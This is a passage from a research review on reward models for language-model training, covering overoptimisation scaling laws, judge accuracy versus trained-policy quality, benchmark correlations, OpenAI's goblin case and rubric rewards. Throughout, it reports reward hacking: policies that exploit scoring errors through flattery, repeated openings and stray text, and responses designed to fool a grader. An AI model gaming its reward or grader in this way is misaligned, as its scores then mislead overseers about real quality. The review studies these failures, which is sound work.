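Ding and colleagues report that the ArmoRM score of the chosen answer kept rising with the number of candidates, and they take this as evidence that the small model was not exploiting errors in the score. The result shows that the small model imitates ArmoRM well, but it cannot reveal ArmoRM's own errors, such as ignoring the five-word limit in DivPO's story task. If a cheap model often broke word limits that GPT-4o followed, ArmoRM might rate the two models' answers as equally good, and neither the router nor the evaluation would detect the difference. Ding and colleagues defend their choice of ArmoRM separately. They also evaluate the router with BLEU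 and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference text, although they note that these often agree weakly with human judgment.

An average drop of 0.8% is also hard to interpret because it could mean a negligible loss on every request, or a loss of 16% on one request in twenty and none on the rest. The percentage also depends on where the score's zero lies. A fall from 10 to 9.92 is a drop of 0.8%, but if every score were 30 points higher, the same fall would be a drop of 0.2%.

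### What an outside measure reveals

Lu and colleagues used a reward model called QwenRM to train Zooter but evaluated Zooter in other ways. Their six candidate language models, each with 13 billion parameters, included models specialised in mathematics and code. The researchers also tested a method that needs more computation, in which all six models answer and a reward model picks the answer to return.

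AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use GPT-4 as the judge. The last column averages three tests with right answers: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The row for a random choice is the average of the six models' results.

| How to choose the answer | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Tests with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the six models | 0.73 | 6.29 | 34.5 |
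| Always Llama-2-Chat | 0.91 | 6.72 | 32.3 |
| Always WizardLM | 0.89 | 7.15 | 44.2 |
| Zooter | 0.93 | 7.11 | 34.2 |
| OpenAssistant reward model picks | 0.79 | 6.59 | 35.1 |
| QwenRM picks | 0.92 | 7.26 | 38.6 |
| UltraRM picks | 0.92 | 7.18 | 40.1 |
| A perfect picker | 0.98 | 8.25 | 75.3 |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that Zooter ranked first on 44% of 26 subtasks, compared with 31% for Llama-2-Chat, the best single model on average. But on the tests with right answers, Zooter did no better than choosing a model at random. UltraRM was the best selector on those tests, but using WizardLM for every question scored higher. The researchers acknowledge that their reward models had trouble judging knowledge, mathematics and code.

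UltraRM achieved 76% of the possible improvement over a random choice on AlpacaEval and 45% on MT-Bench, but only 14% on the tests with right answers. One explanation is that reward models and GPT-4 both rate certain styles highly, which would raise the first two figures without making the answers more correct. The 14% may also be low because 75.3 is an unrealistic target, since the perfect picker gets credit whenever any of the six models is right, even by a lucky guess. These reward models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better on mathematics.

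*RoBoN* (2025) spreads a fixed number of attempts over several language models. To reduce dependence on the reward score, it also uses how far the models' answers agree. Agreement is informative when independent attempts reach the same number, but it would be much less useful for poems, where a good response may resemble none of the others.

The clearest warning in Lu and colleagues' results comes from the OpenAssistant reward model. On AlpacaEval, letting it choose among six answers gave 0.79, while always using Llama-2-Chat gave 0.91. Expected Reward Prediction seems to use the same reward model for its main results, and by that model's scores its router had lower regret than any fixed model at the same cost. The two studies used different language models and prompts, so the router may still have chosen well, but its regret would have looked just as low if it had not, because it was measured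 only with the OpenAssistant scores.

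## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

Best-of-n, filtering and routing choose among existing responses or language models. In training, the developer repeatedly adjusts a language model, called the **policy**, so that its responses score higher. As its writing changes, the policy can produce responses unlike any the developer used to test the reward model.

### How a small bonus takes over

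Developers usually try to raise the average score without letting the policy change too much. If π₀ is the original policy and π is the trained one, a common objective is

average score − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the trained policy's responses. It is 0 if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that the original would rarely have written. The developer chooses β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the original. The policy that maximises this objective is

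π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. An offset c(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so it cancels, as it does in best-of-n. But any difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt multiplies their odds by e^(difference/β).

Suppose 1% of the original policy's harbour poems flatter the user, and flattery adds 0.5 to a poem's score. Apart from this bonus, scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to flattery. The bonus changes the ranking of only about 0.3% of random pairs, so an accuracy test would almost certainly miss it. Best-of-16 would return a flattering poem about 2% of the time. A policy that maximised the objective would flatter the user in 11% of its poems with β = 0.2, in 60% with β = 0.1 and in more than 99% with β = 0.05. Real training usually stops before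 it reaches the maximum, but every step pushes the policy towards more flattery.

### The overoptimisation curve

The classic study of this problem is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality, and trained smaller reward models to predict which of two responses it would score higher. As they pushed up a smaller model's score, the larger model's "gold" score first rose and then fell. This is **overoptimisation**. With d = √KL as the distance from the original policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

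best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a value of a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also reduced overoptimisation. A KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early.

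Training can also move a policy much further than sampling can. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates. Reaching a KL of 20 would take about 1.3 billion candidates. Gao and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning needs a larger KL for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

They attribute most of the decline to responses outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

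*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to improve. It assumes that the quality of possible responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and proves that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons in the data and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The bound resembles the limit of √(2 ln n) on the gain from best-of-n, because comparisons also help to find the best of a limited number of responses. If p is 1%, increasing the data from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations. The useful KL rises from 6.4 to 8.7. A developer who lets the policy move further than this gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

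The researchers tested the square-root form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

Both studies use a reward model to define true quality, so neither can detect errors in the preferences themselves, such as when a majority prefers the smoother legal memo that cites an invented precedent.

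### Symptoms in stories

Overoptimisation can be visible in the text of a story. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a policy trained to write stories using its own verdicts on them. Its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 before training to 13.6 afterwards. The policy also inserted stray non-English text and symbols into ordinary sentences, presumably because its verdicts did not penalise them.

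Most symptoms are harder to recognise, so researchers often compare the reward model's score with a second measure not used in training. In experiments on short stories and clinical counselling, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) treats a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward score as the sign of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model's scoring. This pattern is good evidence of a problem, but its absence is weaker evidence that there is none, because the benchmark and the reward model may both give high scores to responses with the same faults.

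### A more accurate judge can train a worse writer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether the reward models that judge stories most accurately also train the best policies. All their models belong to the Qwen3 family. The study had four stages:

1. The researchers trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs from LitBench, whose labels come from Reddit votes. This judge, called Gold, agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.
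2. Gold labelled about 22,000 pairs of human stories, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. **Direct judges** give only a verdict and learned by imitating Gold's. **Reasoning judges** write out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for reaching Gold's verdict.
3. The researchers used each judge to train policies. At every step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the training made the preferred story more probable. This method is called online DPO.
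4. Every 10 steps, the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories. Gold compared the samples, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. These are Bradley–Terry scores on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

On the fixed pairs of human stories, reasoning judges of every size agreed with Gold more often than direct judges of the same size. But in training, direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows the Elo lead of the policy trained with the direct judge, and how often Gold is expected to prefer its stories.

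| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the direct judge at the peak (95% interval) | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

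Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. However, the intervals show only how much the ratings would change with a different sample of Gold's verdicts, and do not include variation between training runs. The eight settings are also not independent, because the same two 4-billion-parameter judges appear in four of them. Even if they were independent, one kind of judge or the other would win at least seven of the eight by chance alone 7% of the time.

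Comparing peak ratings adds some noise, because a peak can reflect a lucky jump. In a separate comparison, one policy's rating jumped from 414 to 542 in ten training steps. To reduce this noise, Raychev and colleagues also averaged the five highest ratings from each run. The direct judges were again ahead in seven of eight settings, and their average lead fell only from 126 points to 107.

A second experiment compared versions of one reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. The version saved after 250 steps agreed with Gold on 79.2% of the fixed pairs, and the version saved after 300 steps agreed on 82.3%. The 250-step version trained the better policy, so a developer who chose the more accurate judge would have picked the wrong one. Only a repeat with new training runs could show that the difference was not luck.

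The study also recorded a clear case of overoptimisation. A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached its highest Gold rating, 803, at step 320. By step 460, its rating from the training judge had risen by 163 points, but its Gold rating had fallen to 501. Given one story from each step, the training judge would pick the later one about 72% of the time, and Gold would pick it about 15% of the time.

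Larger policies may reach this point sooner. With the same size of reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference to when quality peaked, though they tested only two sizes and measured KL instead of training steps.

In this study, letting the policy move further from the original model by reducing the β of online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002 raised its peak Gold rating from 357 to 1,122 with a direct judge. Larger judges generally helped too, even when they were larger than the policy. So a developer who cares about quality should not simply minimise change, at least when the judge is good and training is short.

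### What Gold can and cannot measure

No person rated the policies' stories in this study. Gold was trained on votes on human stories, and its 79% agreement with those votes does not show how well it judges stories by a policy trained for hundreds of steps to win comparisons. Gold is also a direct judge from the Qwen3 family, like the smaller judges that did best. Raychev and colleagues suggest that trained judges may revert to the preferences of their original models on unfamiliar text. If so, Gold and the direct judges could share preferences that have little to do with quality. The researchers have not tested this idea.

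A different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared stories from the policies at their peaks, using 40 prompts for each size of training judge. It preferred the policy trained with the direct judge in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The combined result is 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%, so the follow-up does not establish which kind of judge trains better policies.

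Gold's ratings imply that the two figures should have been about 69% and 82%, but they were 42.5% and 62.5%. The advantage of direct judges therefore looks much smaller in the second judge's results, although all four figures are uncertain. The second judge compared each pair in only one order, and any inconsistency would have moved its results towards 50%.

A policy can also score well while writing repetitive stories. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the direct judge had the same opening line. Gold still rated this policy above the one trained with the reasoning judge, even though the latter's stories repeated fewer lines. A judge that sees two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others begin the same way. A person who reads only one story would miss it too, but a daily user would soon notice.

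### Why the kind of error matters

Two judges with the same accuracy can train very different policies, because their errors can push the policy in different directions. In DPO, let Δ be the change in the log-odds of the better story against the worse one since the original policy. With a correct label, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), and its gradient is −σ(−βΔ)β∇Δ. With a wrong label, the loss is −log σ(−βΔ), and its gradient is σ(βΔ)β∇Δ. Since σ(βΔ) + σ(−βΔ) = 1, the wrong label changes the gradient by exactly β∇Δ, which depends on the pair.

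Suppose that in 15% of the pairs, only one story opens with a stock line about rain, and that story is always the worse one. Judge X is right on 80% of pairs of every kind. Judge Y always chooses the stock opening in those pairs but is right on all the others, so its accuracy is 85%.

With judge X, four out of five comparisons involving the stock opening push the policy away from it, and the opening becomes rarer. With judge Y, every such comparison pushes the policy towards it, until nearly every story opens with rain. By then, both stories in a new pair usually have the stock opening, so judge Y has few chances to make its one kind of mistake. If the developer measured judge Y's accuracy again on the policy's latest stories, it would be close to 100%.

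Random errors slow training, while systematic errors are ones the policy can exploit. A small fixed test set rarely distinguishes the two. This could explain why the less accurate judges in Raychev and colleagues' study often trained better policies, but the researchers did not save the data needed to check.

Their comparison also can't show whether written reasoning caused the result. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the direct judges by imitation, so the difference in training could have caused it instead.

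### Do benchmarks predict training results?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test with human votes. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and another, picked at random by rank, became the rejected one. The researchers trained each copy on its pairs with DPO, then put all nine on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' responses. Over six days, visitors cast 12,190 votes on these nine models and a few models without this training.

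*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues' own summary of the study, also lists how often each reward model agreed with earlier human votes on hard prompts. The table compares this accuracy with the Arena score of the policy trained with that reward model.

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
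| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *No further training* | | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model. The margin of error was about 10 points, so the reward models used to train these four probably made little difference. The best policy's lead of 38 points means that people would prefer it to the untrained model about 55% of the time.

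All nine reward models had done well on the first RewardBench, yet their RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Accuracy on the human votes that Frick and colleagues collected predicted the Arena scores much better, and their best measures reached a correlation of 0.77. With nine models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many measures on the same nine models, which tends to make the best ones look better than they are.

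The correlation between the accuracies in the table and the Arena score is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Several of the researchers also helped to develop the Athene language model. The votes were blind, so their involvement is unlikely to have affected the Arena scores, but the benchmark needs testing on other reward models before developers can rely on it.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the Arena score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. That would be a problem for creative and professional work if the reward model is weakest there. The categories in this analysis were mathematics, coding, instruction following and three kinds of general prompt, so the result is worth testing in those other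 fields.

The experiment probably understates overoptimisation, because the reward models scored only responses from the original model, and none that the policies wrote later in training.

### The same reward model in selection and in training

Malik and colleagues directly compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to each question from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices.

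For reinforcement learning, the researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model from Ai2, with a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The last two columns below use different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within each column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
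|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, poor scores on the benchmark | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark does identify very poor reward models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Above a score of about 50, however, higher scores do not predict better results from PPO. The reward model that scored 49.8 raised the policy's average to 60.2. The one that scored 72.9 raised it only to 54.5, although it was the best of the 17 at choosing among finished responses. Without the three very poor models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result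 is −0.72.

The most accurate reward models in this test were built on a different model from the policy. Malik and colleagues identify this mismatch as the main problem, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful. They found a similar drop with other benchmarks, and a smaller one when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Nobody has shown why the mismatch matters so much. The researchers advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

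*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with improvement in training. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy was a better predictor. The researchers used the score of another reward model, ArmoRM, as their measure of true quality, and saw similar trends when they replaced it with a Skywork model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. The paper reports that its benchmark predicts training results better than earlier ones do. Like the other benchmarks, it has not been tested on policies that write fiction for professional readers or draft documents for lawyers, so it is unknown how well accuracy predicts training results in those fields.

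### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward can change a widely used model in a way nobody intended. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher had noticed some "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers, so OpenAI included both words when it checked the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

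The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the Nerdy personality as without it.

The personality's instructions alone could have explained this, so OpenAI examined the training. It compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it examined or how large the difference in scores was, but even a small bonus can have a large effect when training applies it repeatedly.

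OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of creatures became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. The same network produces both kinds of response, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a behaviour will appear only in the setting where it was rewarded.

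Reusing the model's own writing then reinforced the habit. Some responses the policy wrote during training became examples for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

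OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a model trained on preferences or, for example, from a general language model given written instructions. The case is therefore evidence about learned or automatic rewards in general, but it does not show how often preference-trained reward models cause such habits. It also rests on OpenAI's own analysis, which outsiders cannot check.

The goblin case resembles the stories with the same opening line. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so there was little reason to penalise it when scoring one response at a time. The problem was how often the creatures appeared, which became clear only when people looked at many responses together.

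OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered them out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them.

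## Which changes make the scores more accurate, and what do they leave unsolved?

OpenAI could filter references to goblins out of its training data because the words were easy to search for once people noticed them. Most errors in a score are harder to find, so researchers have tried to make the scores more accurate. The best evidence from human readers supports training a reward model on professionals' choices for the specific task, but that evidence covers only one kind of story. The other changes have produced smaller gains, or their evidence comes from outside creative writing.

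### Learning from screenwriters

General preference data contain few expert judgments of fiction. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected such judgments for the task of continuing a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what happens next. Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. The researchers used these choices to train a generative reward model that writes an analysis of both continuations before choosing one.

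The training labels came without reasons, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reasons. It analysed each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice. About 1,400 pairs passed this filter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate these analyses, then used reinforcement learning on the other pairs, with a reward of +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't. To get more data, they added pairs on which several LLM judges agreed in both orders.

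The table shows how often each model agreed with screenwriters on 500 other pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with them on 62.0% of these pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60.0%.

| Size of the starting model | Scalar reward model | Generative, imitation only | Generative, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14B | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32B | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

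With 500 pairs, each accuracy figure has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The largest model's 6.3-point lead over Claude is therefore probably real, but even the best scalar model may have done no better than chance.

The advantage of written reasoning here may depend on the amount of data. On LitBench, which has about ten times as many human-labelled pairs, a scalar model reached 78% and written reasoning lowered accuracy. A scalar model has to train a new final layer from the labels, whereas a generative one can build on what the language model already writes about stories. It is also unclear how many of the 4,000 training pairs here came from people. The main text describes them as screenwriters' work, but an appendix says that Gemini, Claude and similar models supplied the preference data for both kinds of reward model.

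Li and colleagues then used the 32-billion-parameter generative model to train a 72-billion-parameter policy. People compared the policy's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same policy before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A policy trained with the scalar reward model and a standard method | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
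| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second row combines two changes, because the researchers also altered how much each training example counts. In another comparison, they changed only the reward model, and the policy trained with the generative reward model won 62.7% of the time. The more accurate reward model therefore led to better writing, which did not happen in Raychev and colleagues' study of stories.

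Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model reflects the taste of its annotators, and they have not tested it on poetry or screenplays. The model may also reward faithfulness more than originality. The prompt for labelling the extra pairs lists four general criteria: agreement with the outline, consistent characters, a logical and fluent story, and suitable pacing. The judge must also write criteria for the particular task, but none of the general ones covers originality or a distinctive voice.

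### Learning from missing requirements

The training method that accompanies W²Bench makes preference pairs as the benchmark does, by removing requirements from the request, so nobody has to choose between responses. If the request is for a twelve-line poem about a harbour, ending with a question, the rejected poem might come from a version that leaves out the question.

This addresses a weakness of general reward models, which often miss broken constraints. Ren and colleagues used their reward model to train several language models on about 13,000 writing requests. The table compares ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by the model's scores on two automatic writing benchmarks.

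| Training | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 21.5 |
| Imitating example responses | 59.4 | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model | 61.2 | 23.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B as an LLM judge | 62.1 | 24.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with Ren and colleagues' reward model | 64.4 | 26.1 |

On WritingBench's literature and art tasks, the score rose from 53.0 to 59.0. Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B, which started at 74.9 overall, improved by 1.3 points, and Llama-3.1-8B by 1.5. The three scorers in the table rank in the same order on W²Bench, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark predicts training results, but the order of three scorers would match by chance one time in six.

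The main results include no human ratings of the trained models' writing, and results on a third benchmark suggest that some models gained coverage but lost some style. Distill-Qwen-14B's score for breadth and depth rose from 70.0 to 76.3, while coherence fell from 94.4 to 92.7 and clarity from 92.1 to 90.6. The falls are small, and Qwen2.5-7B improved on every dimension, but a reward for meeting more requirements could plausibly improve coverage while weakening style. Nothing in the method teaches the reward model which of two poems is better if both meet the same requirements, such as having twelve lines and ending with a question.

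### A prompted judge instead of a trained reward model

A developer can also get the reward from an LLM judge, which avoids training on preference pairs and lets the developer change the criteria by editing a prompt. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM judge with a trained reward model for teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings, such as wishes for the New Year or for someone with a new car.

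For the reward model, several language models debated the strengths and weaknesses of each greeting, and the researchers turned their conclusions into 7,896 preference pairs. They improved the LLM judge through a contest in which one language model wrote poor greetings that were hard to recognise as poor, and the judge tried to detect them. Whenever the judge was wrong, a third model received the correct label and wrote advice for improving the judge. Human experts then rated the trained models' greetings. The table shows the percentage they considered excellent.

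| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Common greetings | Less common greetings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Imitation of good examples | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the LLM judge | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the LLM judge only | 95.0 | 92.4 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge produces better writing, but chance could easily explain the difference. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which fits 500 greetings per cell. At that sample size, the best results for the two methods differ by about two greetings in the first column and six in the second. The evidence that the judge is more convenient is stronger, because training with the judge worked without the imitation stage, while training with the reward model alone did not converge.

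The judge was also lenient. On 2,000 greetings that the researchers had labelled by how often users clicked on and copied them, it accepted 97.7% of the popular ones. Its precision of 78.5% implies that it also accepted about 267 of the 1,000 unpopular ones. The judge scores each greeting 0 or 1, and the training method compares each score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so when every greeting in a group passes, the policy receives no signal to improve. This may matter little for a New Year's wish, but for a novel the judge needs to distinguish good writing from very good writing.

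In experiments on longer writing, Ren and colleagues got better results from a prompted judge than from a general Skywork reward model, but their own task-specific reward model beat both. The best trained model also matched screenwriters' choices more often than either prompted judge did. A prompted judge therefore seems a reasonable substitute for a general reward model, but a weaker substitute for one trained on good labels from the task itself. Newer judges could change this.

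### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with a list of criteria. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a three-year-old can take a compound cold medicine along with acetaminophen (paracetamol). One criterion requires the answer to warn that the cold medicine may contain the same drug and that the combined dose could damage the liver. A judge who prefers the clearer of two answers could overlook a missing warning, but a grader who checks this criterion has to look for it.

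Experts can write the criteria, or a language model can write them for each question. The grader gives the answer a score sₖ on each criterion, and the simplest reward is a weighted sum, Σ wₖsₖ. Suppose the warning about liver damage has a weight of 3, and clear language, a reassuring tone and advice on when to see a doctor each have a weight of 1. An answer that omits the warning but meets the other three criteria scores 3, the same as a curt answer that gives only the warning.

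*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents such compensation by marking some criteria as essential. An answer's total reward is 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. If the warning is essential, the first answer scores 0 and the second still scores 3. The rule can also give both answers 0 when both are bad, a case in which clinicians' preferences hide the danger.

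Jin and colleagues instead train a reward model to give a separate score for each dimension of medical quality. Language models write the questions and the criteria, and a strong LLM judge rates answers of varying quality against them. The reward model then turns the question and an answer into a list of numbers, o, and the question and a description of one dimension into another list, p. The score on that dimension is the length of o in the direction of p:

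score = o · p / |p|.

Training pushes this score up for better answers and pushes those answers closer to the line through p. Jin and colleagues contrast this with *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 framework in which a language model writes criteria for each question and an LLM judge applies them throughout training. A trained reward model avoids the need to run that judge. However, Jin and colleagues' final reward is a plain sum of the dimension scores, so a good score for communication can make up for a poor one on safety.

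Jin and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter policy scored 62.7 out of 100 on HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, it scored 44.7. They report improvements of 45% and 85% over the original Qwen model, which implies that the original scored about 43 and 24. The policy also learned from examples of good answers, and the paper has no figures that separate the effect of the reward model from that of the examples. The paper also doesn't measure how well the reward model agrees with clinicians. The company that sells the system ran the study. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning to cover the points that rubrics usually contain.

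### How a policy can fool the grader

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence about how reliably a model can apply criteria, but their tasks involve answering questions about images, not writing prose. When a program can check a criterion, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a number, and the program compares it with the correct one. The language model is not shown the correct value, so it cannot copy that value instead of extracting the one in the response. An LLM judge grades the remaining criteria, about 39% of the total.

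On three training datasets, this method raised the average score across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. Yu and colleagues also tested how often different versions of the grader gave responses undeserved credit.

| Version of the grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: plausible but wrong | Undeserved credit: designed to fool the grader |
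|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program to check values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Correct values visible to the extractor | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

The three versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a standard test would not reveal the weaknesses shown in the last three columns. Correct answers help a judge compare legal responses, but here they make it easier for the judge to credit a response with something it never states.

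Even 18% can matter in training. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 10% of the time, but also finds a trick that earns full credit 18% of the time. The trick has the higher expected reward, so training will favour it until attempts to solve the problem succeed more often than the trick.

### Can a rubric capture style?

A rubric can catch faults that someone can name and check. A grader can check whether each case in a legal memo exists, or whether a story keeps to the point of view the user asked for. Style is harder because applying the criterion often takes the same judgment the rubric was supposed to replace. Wei and colleagues' rubric for greetings gives creativity 30% of the weight and includes criteria such as unique metaphors. A grader that can't tell a fresh metaphor from a stale one will apply that criterion no better than it would judge the whole greeting. This may be why giving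 LLM judges a rubric barely changed their accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench.

Replacing "uses a fresh metaphor" with "contains a metaphor" makes the criterion easier to check, but also easier for a policy to satisfy without writing well, for example by putting a metaphor in every line.

Adding up criteria creates another problem, because each one contributes the same amount regardless of the rest of the text. In a plain poem, one striking image may work because the other lines have none. A rubric with separate points for vivid imagery and plain language misses this effect. Adding a criterion such as "the imagery suits the poem" would account for it, but the grader would then have to make an overall judgment again.

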